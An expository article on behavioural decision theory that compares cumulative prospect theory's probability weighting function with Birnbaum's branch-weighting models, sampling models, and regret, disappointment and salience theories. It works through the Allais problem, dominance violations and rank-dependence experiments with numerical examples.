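# Critiques of and alternatives to probability weighting in risky choice

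## The weighting function in cumulative prospect theory and what its critics dispute

Probability weighting is the idea that people choosing between risky options treat a stated probability as if it were higher or lower than it is, so that a 1% chance counts as more than 1% and a 90% chance as less than 90%. Psychologists and economists who study decision making under risk ask people to choose between gambles, which are lists of possible payoffs with known probabilities. Tversky and Kahneman (1992) gave probability weighting its best-known form, cumulative prospect theory (CPT), in *Advances in Prospect Theory*. CPT is now the most popular model of such choices. Its critics accept many of the experimental results behind it but doubt that a probability weighting function produces them.

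### Expected utility and the Allais problem

The oldest rule for valuing a gamble is its expected value: multiply each payoff by its probability and add up the results. A coin toss for $100 or nothing has an expected value of $50. Yet most people would rather have $45 for sure, as Birnbaum (2018), in *Behavioral Models of Decision Making Under Risk*, notes. Daniel Bernoulli proposed an explanation in 1738. People care about the utility of money, its subjective value, and each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. Expected utility theory therefore replaces each payoff x with its utility u(x):

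EU = sum of p × u(x) over all payoffs

Suppose utility is the square root of the payoff, ignoring the person's other wealth. The coin toss then has an expected utility of 0.5 × 10 = 5, the same as a sure $25, so $45 is easily the better choice. In 1947 von Neumann and Morgenstern derived expected utility theory from four axioms of preference, and many economists came to treat it as the definition of rational choice under risk.

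Bernoulli bent the scale of money and left the scale of probability straight. In expected utility theory one percentage point of probability has the same effect wherever it falls, whether it lifts a chance from 33% to 34% or from 99% to certainty. The French economist Maurice Allais attacked this feature in 1953 with a pair of choices that economists call the common-consequence problem. Kahneman and Tversky ran a version of it in 1979 with payoffs in Israeli pounds, which Kellen, Steiner and colleagues, in *Modeling choice paradoxes under risk*, restate in dollars:

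| | Safer option | Riskier option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Problem 1 | A: $2,400 for sure | B: 33% chance of $2,500, 66% chance of $2,400, 1% chance of nothing |
| Problem 2 | C: 34% chance of $2,400, otherwise nothing | D: 33% chance of $2,500, otherwise nothing |

In the first problem 82% of respondents chose A, and in the second 83% chose D. Set u(0) = 0 and write out what each choice implies:

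A over B: u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500) + 0.66u(2,400), so 0.34u(2,400) > 0.33u(2,500).

D over C: 0.33u(2,500) > 0.34u(2,400).

No utility function satisfies both lines. The second problem is the first with a 66% chance of $2,400 removed from each option, and under expected utility theory, removing something both options share cannot reverse a preference.

### The curve and the fourfold pattern

Both choices make sense if the last percentage point before certainty matters more than a percentage point in the middle of the scale. A probability weighting function w(p) builds this in by turning each stated probability into the weight it seems to have in choice. Tversky and Kahneman used a form with a single parameter, g:

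w(p) = p^g / (p^g + (1 − p)^g)^(1/g)

When the parameter g equals 1, the weighting function returns the probability unchanged. Tversky and Kahneman's median estimate for gains was g = 0.61, which produces an inverse-S curve that is steep near 0 and 1 and flatter in between. At this value, w(0.01) is about 0.055, more than five times the stated probability, and w(0.90) is about 0.71. The curve crosses the diagonal at roughly one third. The curve for losses is slightly straighter, with g = 0.69.

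CPT also keeps a curved scale for money, but applies it to gains and losses instead of total wealth. The value of a gain x is x^0.88, and a loss of the same size counts 2.25 times as much. Because 0.88 is close to 1, the scale is nearly straight within gains and within losses. For gambles that involve only one or the other, the weighting curve therefore accounts for most of the risk aversion and risk seeking that CPT predicts.

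Tversky and Kahneman took these numbers from an experiment with 25 graduate students. A computer showed each gamble next to seven sure amounts, and the student chose between the gamble and each amount. A second, finer set of amounts then narrowed down the certainty equivalent, the sure sum the student treated as equal in value to the gamble. Some of the median certainty equivalents appear below, beside the sums the formula gives.

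| Gamble | Expected value | Certainty equivalent from the formula | Median certainty equivalent observed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 5% chance to win $100 | $5 | $10 | $14 |
| 95% chance to win $100 | $95 | $77 | $78 |
| 5% chance to lose $100 | −$5 | −$8 | −$8 |
| 95% chance to lose $100 | −$95 | −$83 | −$84 |

The four rows show the fourfold pattern. People seek risk when a gain is unlikely, valuing the gamble at more than its expected value, as buyers of lottery tickets do. They avoid risk when a gain is likely. These attitudes reverse for losses. When a loss is unlikely, people would pay $8 to avoid an expected loss of $5, as buyers of insurance do, but when a loss is likely, they gamble on avoiding it. One curve produces all four attitudes because it raises small probabilities and lowers large ones, and raising the probability of an outcome makes a gamble more attractive if the outcome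 is a gain but less attractive if it is a loss.

The pattern held for 22 of the 25 students individually. The close match in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because Tversky and Kahneman estimated the parameters from these same answers. They also recommended the formula mainly for probabilities between 0.05 and 0.95, because people sometimes exaggerate a very small chance and sometimes ignore it. The answers were also noisy. When students valued the same gamble in two sessions, the correlation across students between the two sets of answers averaged only 0.55.

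### Why the weights depend on rank

The simplest way to use the curve is to weight each probability separately, adding up w(p) × v(x), where v(x) is the value of payoff x. The psychologist Ward Edwards used a model of this kind in 1954, and Kahneman and Tversky built their original prospect theory of 1979 on a variant of it. It has an awkward consequence, which Birnbaum illustrates with two gambles:

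- I: 1% chance of $100, 1% chance of $99, 98% chance of $98
- J: 50% chance of $102, 50% chance of $101

Every payoff in gamble J is higher than every payoff in gamble I. But w(0.50) is only 0.42, so the two weights in J add up to 0.84, while the three weights in I (0.055, 0.055 and 0.871) add up to 0.98. If each payoff's value equals its dollar amount, weighting each probability separately gives I a score of about 96 and J a score of about 85. The worse gamble scores higher because some of its probability is split into small portions, which the weighting function inflates.

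In 1979 Kahneman and Tversky dealt with such cases by adding rules outside the formula. Before valuing the options, they supposed, people edit them and throw out any that is plainly worse than another. They also used a different formula for gambles with two positive payoffs. CPT makes the patches unnecessary by applying an idea of the economist John Quiggin, who in 1982 proposed transforming cumulative probabilities instead of individual ones. For gains, the theory ranks the payoffs from best to worst and gives each one this decision weight:

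decision weight of x = w(chance of getting x or more) − w(chance of getting strictly more than x)

For losses, the ranking starts from the worst payoff. In a gamble that contains only gains or only losses, the weights always add up to 1, so splitting probability among more outcomes can no longer increase the total weight. Under this method, J is worth about $101.40 and I about $98.10.

Gamble B from the Allais problem illustrates the calculation. Its best payoff, $2,500, gets a weight of w(0.33) = 0.334. The middle payoff, $2,400, gets w(0.99) − w(0.33) = 0.912 − 0.334 = 0.577, with rounding. The zero payoff gets the remaining 1 − 0.912 = 0.088, almost nine times its stated probability of 1%. If the value of $2,400 is 1 unit, the value of $2,500 is 1.037 units, and B is worth 0.334 × 1.037 + 0.577 = 0.92, less than the 1 unit for the sure $2,400. In the second problem, C is worth w(0.34)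 = 0.339, less than D at 0.334 × 1.037 = 0.346. CPT therefore predicts the majority choice in both problems.

Rank dependence means that an outcome's weight depends on its rank among the gamble's payoffs as well as its probability. With these numbers, a 1% chance has a weight of 0.055 when it leads to the best payoff and 0.088 when it leads to the worst. When there is also a 33% chance of something better, the 1% chance has a weight of w(0.34) − w(0.33), or 0.005.

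Because CPT ranks payoffs, it implies two principles, and much of the later argument concerns them. The first is stochastic dominance. One gamble dominates another if its chance of paying at least x is no lower for any x and higher for some x, and CPT requires that people prefer the dominating gamble. The second is coalescing. If each payoff listed with its probability is called a branch, then merging two branches that have the same payoff, or splitting one, must leave the gamble's value unchanged. Kellen and colleagues give the example of an 85% chance of $100 and a 15% chance of $50. Listing the $50 twice, at 10% and 5%, should not change how anyone values the gamble.

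Both principles follow from the formula once its terms are rearranged. For three gains x > y > z with probabilities p, q and the remainder, the value of the gamble is

v(z) + w(p + q) × [v(y) − v(z)] + w(p) × [v(x) − v(y)]

The theory values a gamble by starting with the value of its worst payoff and adding, for each better payoff, the step up in value multiplied by the weighted probability of getting at least that payoff. If w rises with p, raising one of these probabilities cannot lower the total, and splitting a branch leaves them all unchanged. This holds whatever the value of g, whether or not the curve is an inverse S, and however people value money, which makes the two principles far better targets for an experiment than the curve. If choices fit badly with g = 0.61, a defender of the theory can estimate another value of g. But no weighting function can account for people reliably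 preferring a dominated gamble or changing their minds when a branch is split, so defenders have to attribute those choices to error or to something that happens before valuation.

### The case for the theory and where its critics divide

Much of CPT's appeal is that it needs only five parameters (two exponents for value, two values of g and the multiplier for losses) to account for the Allais choices, the purchase of both lottery tickets and insurance, and the reluctance to accept even-chance bets that mix gains with losses. People still overweight small chances when the stakes are high. Tversky and Kahneman point to experiments that Kachelmeier and Shehata ran with master's students in Beijing, who could earn about three times their normal monthly income in one session. On average, the students priced a 5% chance of a prize at three times its expected value.

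The older findings have also held up. Ruggeri, Alí and colleagues (2020), in *Replicating patterns of prospect theory for decision under risk*, gave the 1979 study's choice problems to 4,098 people in 19 countries and 13 languages, changing only the currencies and amounts. The results replicated for 94% of the problems and for 12 of the 13 contrasts between problems on which Kahneman and Tversky had based their argument, though the effects were often smaller than in 1979. This is strong evidence that the choice patterns are real, but much weaker evidence for the weighting curve, because theories without such a curve can also account for many of these choices, and the 1979 problems were not designed to distinguish CPT from those theories.

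The Allais result depends on how researchers set up the problem. In *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022) re-analysed 81 experiments from 29 studies and called the effect fragile. It appears most reliably when the payoffs are large and hypothetical and the middle payoff is close to the top one, such as $2,400 and $2,500. With small payoffs it can nearly disappear. Blavatskyy and colleagues cite a laboratory experiment by Huck and Müller in which no more than 8% of participants violated expected utility theory. But when Tversky and Kahneman offered 98 Stanford students bets of $10 and $30 on a football game, and paid one student in ten for real, 46% still made the conflicting pair of choices.

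CPT has more trouble explaining how choices change with the way the riskier option spreads its probability. In the 1979 problem, moving from A to B shifts 33 percentage points of probability up to the best payoff and only 1 point down to zero. Blavatskyy and colleagues find that the pattern tends to reverse when experimenters split the shift evenly. Among people who violate expected utility theory, more then take the risk in the first problem and play safe in the second than do the opposite. The 1992 curve does not allow this because, with 10 points moved up and 10 down, taking the risk in the first problem requires the top payoff to be worth more than 2.5 times the middle one, while playing safe in the second requires it to be worth less than 1.4 times.

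Tversky and Kahneman wrote that their formula was "unlikely to be accurate in detail" and suspected that decision weights might shift with the wording of a gamble and with the number and spacing of its payoffs. They also acknowledged that, with cumulative weights, the theory could no longer explain why people in earlier experiments, including their own, chose dominated gambles when the dominance was hard to see. They doubted that a more flexible theory would gain enough accuracy to justify the loss of predictive power.

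The critics think the problem with CPT's weighting function goes beyond its details, but they disagree about where the weight comes from. In CPT, a payoff's weight depends on its rank. Birnbaum argues that it depends on how the gamble is listed, citing experiments in which people violate coalescing and dominance. In theories of salience and regret, it depends on the other option, and a payoff gains weight when it stands out against what the alternative would have paid. Other critics suggest that there is no stable weight, and that errors in judging gambles and in measuring how people value them happen to produce a curve of the same shape.

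## Birnbaum's violations and the view that weight belongs to branches

Some pairs of gambles lead most people to choose the dominated one. Birnbaum and Navarrete (1998), in *Testing Descriptive Utility Theories*, offered 100 undergraduates pairs such as this:

- K: 90% chance of $96, 5% chance of $14, 5% chance of $12
- L: 85% chance of $96, 5% chance of $90, 10% chance of $12

K dominates L because it gives a better chance of winning $96, an equal chance of winning at least $90, and a better chance of winning at least $14. Yet 73 of the 100 students chose L, and on average the group offered $9.40 to have L instead of K. Across four pairs of this type, 70% of choices were for the dominated gamble.

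Both gambles come from a simpler one, a 90% chance of $96 and a 10% chance of $12. Splitting the $12 branch into two 5% branches and raising one of them to $14 gives K. Splitting the $96 branch into 85% and 5% and lowering the smaller piece to $90 gives L. K is therefore slightly better than the original gamble, and L is slightly worse. But K lists one good payoff and two poor ones, while L lists two good payoffs and one poor one.

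No choice of curve lets CPT favour L. Subtracting its value for L from its value for K leaves

[w(0.95) − w(0.90)] × [v(14) − v(12)] + [w(0.90) − w(0.85)] × [v(96) − v(90)]

Every bracket is positive as long as w rises with probability and v rises with money. With Tversky and Kahneman's 1992 estimates, K is only slightly better than L, with a certainty equivalent of $70.27 against $69.73. Careless or undecided people might split evenly between the two, but random choice cannot explain a majority for L. Birnbaum and Navarrete point out that if students chose at random, about 6 in 100 would pick the dominated gamble in all four pairs, but 41 in 100 did.

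### How weight moves between branches

The theory that led to these pairs is older than CPT. In the 1970s, Birnbaum began work on configural weighting, the idea that the weight of one piece of information depends on what accompanies it. When a description calls someone "sincere and mean", people rate that person as unlikeable, as if the bad trait counted for more than the good one. People may weigh the outcomes of a gamble the same way. If the $0 in a coin toss for $100 or nothing counts twice as much as the $100, the toss is worth about $33, so even someone who values money linearly would be risk averse.

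The main version of the theory is the transfer of attention exchange model (TAX). Each branch starts with a weight t(p) that depends on its probability, and then gives a fixed share of it to every branch with a worse payoff. For three branches with payoffs x > y > z and probabilities p, q and r, the value of the gamble is a weighted average:

value = [A × u(x) + B × u(y) + C × u(z)] / (A + B + C)

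A = t(p) − (2d/4) × t(p)

B = t(q) + (d/4) × t(p) − (d/4) × t(q)

C = t(r) + (d/4) × t(p) + (d/4) × t(q)

For students and small prizes, Birnbaum sets t(p) = p^0.7, u(x) = x and the transfer parameter d = 1. The best branch then passes a quarter of its weight to each of the other two, and the middle branch passes a quarter of its own to the worst.

| Gamble and payoffs | Starting weights | Weights after the transfer | Value |
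| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| K: $96, $14, $12 | 0.929, 0.123, 0.123 | 0.464, 0.324, 0.386 | $45.8 |
| L: $96, $90, $12 | 0.892, 0.123, 0.200 | 0.446, 0.315, 0.453 | $63.1 |

Nearly all of the gap comes from splitting. With the same settings, the original two-branch gamble is worth $58.1. Splitting its $12 branch without changing the payoffs lowers the value to $45.2, and splitting its $96 branch instead raises it to $64.7. This happens partly because t(p) is curved, so two 5% branches start with a combined weight of 0.246, while one 10% branch starts with 0.200. The number of branches also affects how much weight moves and which branches receive it.

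A simpler related model, the rank-affected multiplicative model (RAM), does not transfer weight between branches. It multiplies each branch's t(p) by 1, 2 or 3, from the best branch to the worst, and divides by the total. With the same t(p), K is worth $62.9 and L $66.2. Birnbaum and Navarrete designed their experiment with an earlier version of RAM. Its published parameters put K at about $57 and L at about $63, so they had predicted the dominance violation before the students chose.

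RAM and TAX make the same predictions about K and L, so a different test is needed to distinguish them. Suppose two gambles share their best branch, and their other two branches are equally likely. In RAM, the middle branch always has two thirds of the weight of the worst one. In TAX, a likelier top branch transfers more weight to both lower branches, which brings their weights closer together. The ratio of the middle branch's weight to the worst one's rises from 0.63 when the top branch has a 10% chance to 0.78 when it has an 80% chance. CPT's 1992 curve lowers the ratio from 0.47 to 0.36 over the same range. Changing the probability of the shared branch can therefore reverse a preference under TAX or CPT, but never under RAM. Birnbaum and Navarrete report that Birnbaum and Chavez found such reversals in 1997, in tests of what they call distribution independence, and that the results fit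 TAX and contradict RAM.

### Taking the Allais problem apart

If splitting a branch can change a preference, the Allais problem needs reexamining, because its two choices differ in how their branches are listed as well as in what they pay. Birnbaum added intermediate steps to separate these two differences.

| Version | Safer option | Riskier option |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shared branch pays $0, merged | 11% $1 million, 89% $0 | 10% $2 million, 90% $0 |
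| Shared branch pays $0, split | 10% $1 million, 1% $1 million, 89% $0 | 10% $2 million, 1% $0, 89% $0 |
| Shared branch pays $1 million, split | 10% $1 million, 1% $1 million, 89% $1 million | 10% $2 million, 1% $0, 89% $1 million |
| Shared branch pays $1 million, merged | $1 million for sure | 10% $2 million, 89% $1 million, 1% $0 |

Many people choose the riskier option in the top row and the safer one in the bottom row. Splitting or merging branches changes only how the options are listed, so switching choices after that step violates coalescing. The two middle rows differ only in the payoff of the shared 89% branch, so switching between them violates restricted branch independence, the principle that a branch common to both options should not affect the choice.

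Expected utility theory allows neither kind of switch. The original prospect theory, without its editing rules, allows only violations of coalescing, and CPT allows only violations of branch independence. TAX allows both. Under TAX, with the settings above and utility linear in dollars, the riskier option in the top row is worth about $110,000 more than the safer one. Splitting the branches reduces the difference to about $17,000, because it adds weight to the $1 million in the safer option and to the $0 in the riskier one.

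Birnbaum reports strong violations of both principles, and the violations of branch independence are the opposite of what CPT predicts. CPT can explain the Allais paradox only if people become more cautious when the shared branch improves. Kellen and colleagues describe a choice, again from Birnbaum and Chavez, in which people become less cautious. Both options have a 50% chance of the same payoff. The safer option also has a 25% chance of $44 and a 25% chance of $40, while the riskier one has a 25% chance of $98 and a 25% chance of $10. Most people prefer the safer option when the shared payoff is $5 and the riskier one when it is $111.

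When the shared payoff is $5, the 1992 curve gives the $98 a weight of 0.29 and the $10 only 0.13, which favours the risky gamble. When the shared payoff is $111, the $10 becomes the worst payoff and its weight rises to 0.43, which favours the safe one. TAX predicts the observed pattern. It gives the $10 branch twice the weight of the $98 branch when the shared payoff is $5, but only about 1.4 times the weight when it is $111. A defender of CPT could reverse its predictions here by choosing an S-shaped curve instead of an inverse S, but CPT would then no longer explain the Allais paradox or the fourfold pattern.

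### A comparison over 313 choices

Much of this evidence came from short lists of problems designed to produce violations of CPT. Kellen and colleagues gave 55 people in Basel 313 choices that mixed such problems with others, many of them ordinary two-branch gambles from earlier studies of CPT. Coloured pie charts displayed the probabilities. Even so, 78% chose the dominated gamble, L, over K. When the researchers multiplied the payoffs by 1.5, 71% still chose the dominated gamble, and only 11% of participants avoided it both times.

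Splitting also changed preferences directly. In one problem, 62% of participants preferred a gamble with an 85% chance of $100 and a 15% chance of $50 to one with a 95% chance of $100 and a 5% chance of $8. After the researchers split the $50 branch of the first gamble and the $100 branch of the second, only 29% preferred the first.

Kellen and colleagues then fitted three models to each person's choices. Besides CPT and TAX they used an extension of decision field theory, which treats choice as a process of mental sampling. The decision maker imagines one outcome from each gamble, notes which is better and by how much, adds the difference to a running tally, and repeats this until the tally is large enough to settle the matter. If people sample outcomes according to their probabilities, the average result is the same as in expected utility theory. Bhatia's 2014 extension supposes that people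 sometimes lose sight of the probabilities and sample the branches as if all were equally likely. With n branches, and a share s of the sampling done properly, a branch has the weight

s × p + (1 − s)/n

The average estimate of s for gambles on gains was 0.64, which gives a 5% branch in a three-branch gamble a weight of 0.15. With dollars at face value, K is worth $70.8 and L $79.6. The calculation uses no probability weighting function or ranking. Small probabilities gain weight because occasional equal sampling moves every branch's weight towards 1/n, and splitting a branch gives its payoff an extra place in the draw.

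On the problems that tested the paradoxes, predicted and observed choice shares correlated at 0.10 for CPT, 0.69 for TAX and 0.67 for extended decision field theory. In a comparison that penalised models for flexibility, the sampling model did best for 80% of participants, and TAX beat CPT for 89%.

These results support branch weighting more clearly than they support Birnbaum's account of it. The average transfer parameter for gains was −0.12, close to zero and far from Birnbaum's usual value of 1, and simulations showed that the experiment could have detected a large transfer. TAX does not need the transfer in the dominance test, because the curvature of t(p) still makes L worth more than K ($81.6 to $78.6) when d = 0. But without the transfer, TAX cannot explain why people take more risk when a shared payoff rises from $5 to $111. Extended decision field theory cannot explain this increase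 either, since a shared branch adds the same amount to both options. Kellen and colleagues did not test branch independence, but they suggest that people may sample bad payoffs more often than good ones. Adding this assumption would let the model produce the effect but make it less simple.

The violations do not always appear. Kellen and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Birnbaum and Schmidt in which more experienced participants showed fewer violations, and a large 2017 replication project by Erev and colleagues that found no splitting effect. People also seldom choose a dominated gamble when the dominance is easy to see. In the Basel experiment, nobody chose it in one such problem and 7% chose it in another, and Birnbaum and Navarrete recorded a rate of 4%. People seem to reject a dominated option when they notice it and otherwise value gambles in some way that CPT does not describe.

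### Measuring rank dependence directly

Bernheim and Sprenger (2020), in *On the Empirical Validity of Cumulative Prospect Theory*, looked for rank dependence without relying on dominance or splitting. For a gamble with a 40% chance of some payoff X, a 30% chance of $24 and a 30% chance of $18, their test raises the $24 to $29 and measures how far the $18 has to fall before the person is indifferent between the old gamble and the new one. This cut, called the equalizing reduction, shows how much weight the $24 branch has relative to the $18 branch.

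Raising X from $23 to $30 changes the $24 from the best payoff in the gamble to the middle one. Its probability stays the same, and the $18 remains the worst payoff. Under the 1992 curve, the weight of the $24 falls from w(0.3) = 0.318 to w(0.7) − w(0.4) = 0.164, so the equalizing reduction should fall from about $3.41 to $1.76. The observed averages were $4.32 with the lower values of X and $4.34 with the higher ones. Across all the probabilities that Bernheim and Sprenger tried, the change was between −3% and +3%, while conventional estimates of CPT implied a fall of 22% to 46%. The same participants did respond nonlinearly to changes in probability, so the experiment found probability weighting without rank dependence.

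The result fits TAX with its usual settings just as poorly, since those settings imply that the reduction should roughly double, from $1.61 to $3.39, as X rises past $24. It is more consistent with the near-zero transfer in the Basel data and with sampling models in which a branch's rank does not affect its weight.

Bernheim, Royer and Sprenger (2022), in *Robustness of Rank Independence in Risky Choice*, repeated the test online with almost 700 people in seven conditions. They added clearer displays and practice draws. In some conditions they multiplied the payoffs by 4 or 16, and in most they reduced the number of decisions to nine. They also let X drop below $18, or its scaled equivalent. Pooled over all conditions, the average reduction was $4.47 when X was the worst payoff, $4.34 when it was in the middle and $4.39 when it was the best.

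The changes were larger in some individual conditions. With real payments and an increase of $20 instead of $5, the reduction was about 15% smaller when X was the middle payoff than when it was the best, whereas CPT's usual curve predicts that it should be larger. With hypothetical payoffs 16 times the original size, the reduction rose by about 18% when X went from middle to worst. CPT also predicts an increase there, but the 1992 curve implies that the reduction should triple.

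Wakker (2023), in *A criticism of Bernheim & Sprenger's (2020) tests of rank dependence*, rejects both studies. Participants had to make many choices between options that differed by a few dollars, and Wakker thinks they fell back on rules of thumb because the differences were too small to think about. Most of the later conditions raised the payoffs but not the $5 increase, which does not fix this problem. Bernheim and colleagues reply that boredom or low stakes should also have hidden the curved response to probability, which was clearly present. This is a fair reply, though rank effects might be subtler and disappear sooner.

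Wakker's other main objection is that people may ignore a payoff that both options share, which is called cancellation. Changing X would then have no effect, whatever their decision weights. In 1997, Weber and Kirsner removed this problem from an earlier experiment and did find rank dependence. But Bernheim and Sprenger ran a second test with no common payoff, and Bernheim and colleagues made X differ by $1 between the options. Rank dependence did not appear in either test, so cancellation is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

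Wakker also points to a 2007 experiment by Diecidue, Wakker and Zeelenberg, which used differences of at least €20 and mostly supported rank dependence. But it concerned events with unknown probabilities, and some weights changed even when ranks did not. Hirshman and Wu were preparing a corrected replication of the 2020 experiment when Wakker wrote.

The two sides also disagree about splitting. In a further experiment, Bernheim and Sprenger found that people valued a gamble less when one payoff was split into two slightly different ones, and they proposed that people dislike complexity. Wakker counts nine papers in which gambles with more branches were mostly more attractive, three in which they were mostly less attractive and five with mixed results. The nine include the 2017 study by Erev and colleagues, which Kellen and colleagues cite as finding no splitting effect. TAX can accommodate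 both increases and decreases in value, because in the model splitting a good branch raises a gamble's value and splitting a bad one lowers it.

Wakker's best argument against replacing CPT is that weighting each probability separately, as Edwards did in 1954, can value a gamble far above its best payoff. For example, a gamble with a 1% chance of nothing and a 1% chance of each of 99 slightly different payoffs just above $1 would be worth $6.90, more than six times its best payoff. Wakker allows that such weighting may fit laboratory choices as well as CPT does when gambles have no more than about four payoffs, citing Gonzalez and Wu (2022) among others, but it breaks down beyond that. The objection does not apply to TAX or extended decision field theory, because both take a weighted average of the payoffs and so cannot value a gamble above its best payoff or below its worst.

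## Salience, regret and disappointment theories

CPT and TAX value each gamble independently of the other options. In another family of theories, a payoff's effect on choice depends on what people compare it with. They compare it with what the other option would have paid in regret and salience theories, and with what they expected from the gamble itself in disappointment theories. None of these theories contains a probability weighting function, but they can predict choices that look as if people distort probabilities.

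Comparing the outcomes of two options requires knowing which payoffs occur together. Suppose one spin of a wheel of fortune settles two gambles, each of which pays $100 on half of the wheel's fields. It makes no difference which gamble a person picks if both pay on the same fields, but if they pay on opposite fields, one choice always turns out $100 better. Economists call each possible result of the spin a state of the world. A correlation effect is a change in preference that comes only from rearranging payoffs across states. CPT and TAX rule out such effects because the rearrangement does not change either gamble's own payoffs and probabilities.

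### Regret theory and circular preferences

Bell, and separately Loomes and Sugden, proposed regret theory in 1982. People expect to regret a choice if the other option turns out to have paid more, and to be pleased if it would have paid less. In the theory's general form, a person prefers one option to another if

sum of p × c(x, y) over all states > 0

Here p is the probability of a state, and x and y are the payoffs of the two options in that state. The comparison function c is skew-symmetric, meaning that c(x, y) = −c(y, x), so an advantage for one option is an equally large disadvantage for the other. If c(x, y) is simply u(x) − u(y), the rule is the same as expected utility theory. Regret aversion adds the condition that, for any three payoffs h > m > l,

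c(h, l) > c(h, m) + c(m, l)

One large gap between payoffs therefore counts for more than two smaller gaps that add up to it.

A simple version of regret theory squares the dollar gap between the two options' outcomes, keeps its sign, and adds up the results weighted by their probabilities. If a person chooses between a 5% chance of $100 and a sure $5, the gamble comes out $95 ahead 5% of the time and $5 behind otherwise. The sum is 0.05 × 9,025 − 0.95 × 25, or about 428, so the person gambles. For a 95% chance of $100 against a sure $95, the sum is about −428, so the person takes the sure amount. These choices match the fourfold pattern for gains using the stated probabilities. For a 50% chance of $100 against a sure $50, however, the sum is zero, although most people prefer the $50. Bordalo, Gennaioli and Shleifer (2012), in *Salience Theory of Choice Under Risk*, criticize regret theory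 for its difficulty in explaining caution about even-chance gambles.

Regret aversion also permits preferences that go in a circle. Consider three gambles on a wheel with three equal parts:

| Gamble | First part | Second part | Third part |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Q | $20 | $10 | $0 |
| R | $0 | $20 | $10 |
| S | $10 | $0 | $20 |

Gamble Q pays $20 more than R in one part and $10 less in the other two. When these differences are squared, 400 outweighs 100 + 100, so the person prefers Q to R. By the same calculation, they prefer R to S and S to Q. These preferences are intransitive, which neither expected utility theory nor CPT allows.

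In 1991, Loomes, Starmer and Sugden looked for cycles with less symmetrical options, such as a 60% chance of 8, a 30% chance of 18 and a sure 4. A regret-averse person may prefer the 60% chance to the 30% chance, the 30% chance to the sure amount, and the sure amount to the 60% chance. Loewenfeld (2024) recounts in *Essays on correlation-sensitivity in economic decision-making* that the early experiments seemed to find such cycles, but later researchers attributed them to random error. This is a serious worry because three random choices form a cycle a quarter of the time.

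Better tests have not found the intransitive cycles that regret theory predicts. *Risky decision making* (2016) reports that the cycles did not appear in experiments by Birnbaum and Schmidt in 2008 or by Birnbaum and Diecidue in 2015. In one of the 2015 experiments, people would have made intransitive choices if any model in a broad family that includes regret theory were true.

Baillon, Bleichrodt and Cillo (2015), in *A Tailor-Made Test of Intransitive Choice*, measured each participant's regret, then built choices on which regret theory predicted that person would cycle (prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A). They observed only a few cycles, and prospect theory predicted the choices better. Their explanation is that regret theory lets people compare payoffs between options but not within one.

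Loewenfeld instead suspects that the measurement was flawed. Each answer determined the next question, so participants could improve their later options by overstating their answers, which would have looked like regret aversion. A 2023 study by Andersson and colleagues used the same method with online workers and did not reproduce the regret aversion. If Loewenfeld is right, the absence of the predicted cycles is weaker evidence against regret theory, but the theory also loses some of its best supporting evidence.

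### Disappointment within a single gamble

Comparisons within an option are the subject of disappointment theories, which Bell proposed in 1985 and Loomes and Sugden in 1986. A person who wins $50 may be pleased if the alternative was nothing and disappointed if it was $100. Faruk Gul's version of 1991 is the easiest to set beside a weighting curve. Gul takes the gamble's own certainty equivalent as the benchmark and multiplies the weight of every payoff below it by 1 + b. In a gamble with two payoffs, the better one, with probability p, then has the weight

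p / (1 + (1 − p)b)

When b = 0 this is expected utility theory. When b = 1 it turns 0.5 into 0.33.

Extra weight on disappointing payoffs is enough to produce the Allais choices. With b = 1 and money at face value, the gamble with a 1% chance of nothing is worth $2,385, less than the sure $2,400, because its disappointing payoff counts double. In the second problem, the 33% chance of $2,500 is worth $494, more than the $492 value of the 34% chance of $2,400. The same choices follow for any b between about 0.4 and 4.

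The formula undervalues long shots. With b = 1, it turns 0.01 into 0.005 and 0.05 into 0.026, so a 5% chance of $100 is worth $2.60, while Tversky and Kahneman's students valued it at $14. A positive b lowers the weight of the better payoff at every probability, so it can explain caution but cannot by itself explain why people buy lottery tickets. Loomes and Sugden's version can, because it gives large surprises disproportionate weight. For example, a 1% chance of $100 carries a small chance of doing $99 better than expected and a large chance of doing $1 worse.

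Neither version explains the splitting effects that Birnbaum reported, because in both a gamble's value depends only on the total chance of each payoff, however many branches the gamble has. Gul's formula also rules out preferring a dominated gamble.

### Salience theory and the Allais calculation

Bordalo and colleagues replace regret with attention. People notice the states in which the two options pay very different amounts, and give those states too much weight. An example of a function that measures how much a state stands out is

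salience = |x − y| / (|x| + |y| + t)

where t is a small constant, such as 0.1. Salience rises with the gap between the payoffs and falls as both payoffs move away from zero. The gap between $0 and $10 scores 0.99, while the gap between $100 and $110 scores only 0.05.

The person then ranks the states, with k = 1 for the most salient, and multiplies each state's probability by d^k. The discount d lies between 0 and 1, and Bordalo and colleagues use 0.7 as a reference value. After rescaling, the weights add up to 1. In a choice between two options the rescaling makes no difference, and the person prefers the first if

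sum of d^k × p × [v(x) − v(y)] over all states > 0

When d = 1, this too is expected utility theory.

In the first Allais problem, the safer option pays $2,400 for certain. The most salient state is the 1% chance that the riskier option pays nothing. Next comes the 33% chance that it pays $2,500, and last the 66% chance that both pay $2,400. With money at face value and a common factor of d removed, the safer option wins if

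−0.01 × 2,400 + d × 0.33 × 100 < 0

which holds when d is below 24/33, or about 0.73. At that point the salient $0 outweighs a much likelier gain of $100.

In the second problem both options are risky, and nothing in the usual description connects them. Bordalo and colleagues assume that people then treat them as independent, which gives four states:

| Riskier option pays | Safer option pays | Probability | Salience rank |
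| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| $2,500 | $0 | 0.33 × 0.66 = 0.218 | 1 |
| $0 | $2,400 | 0.67 × 0.34 = 0.228 | 2 |
| $2,500 | $2,400 | 0.33 × 0.34 = 0.112 | 3 |
| $0 | $0 | 0.67 × 0.66 = 0.442 | 4 |

The riskier option is chosen if 544.5 − 546.7d + 11.2d² is positive. This expression equals 9 when d = 1 and grows as d falls, so the riskier option is chosen for every d. Anyone with d below 0.73 therefore makes the Allais choices.

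If one draw settles both options, they pay the common amount, $2,400 or $0, in the same 66% of cases. The difference between the options in that state is zero, so the state adds nothing to the sum. The other two states are identical in both problems, so the reversal should vanish. CPT predicts no such change. When Bordalo and colleagues presented the choices this way, 73% of participants took the safer option both times and 7% took the riskier option both times. Only 9% made the Allais pair of choices, and 11% made the opposite pair.

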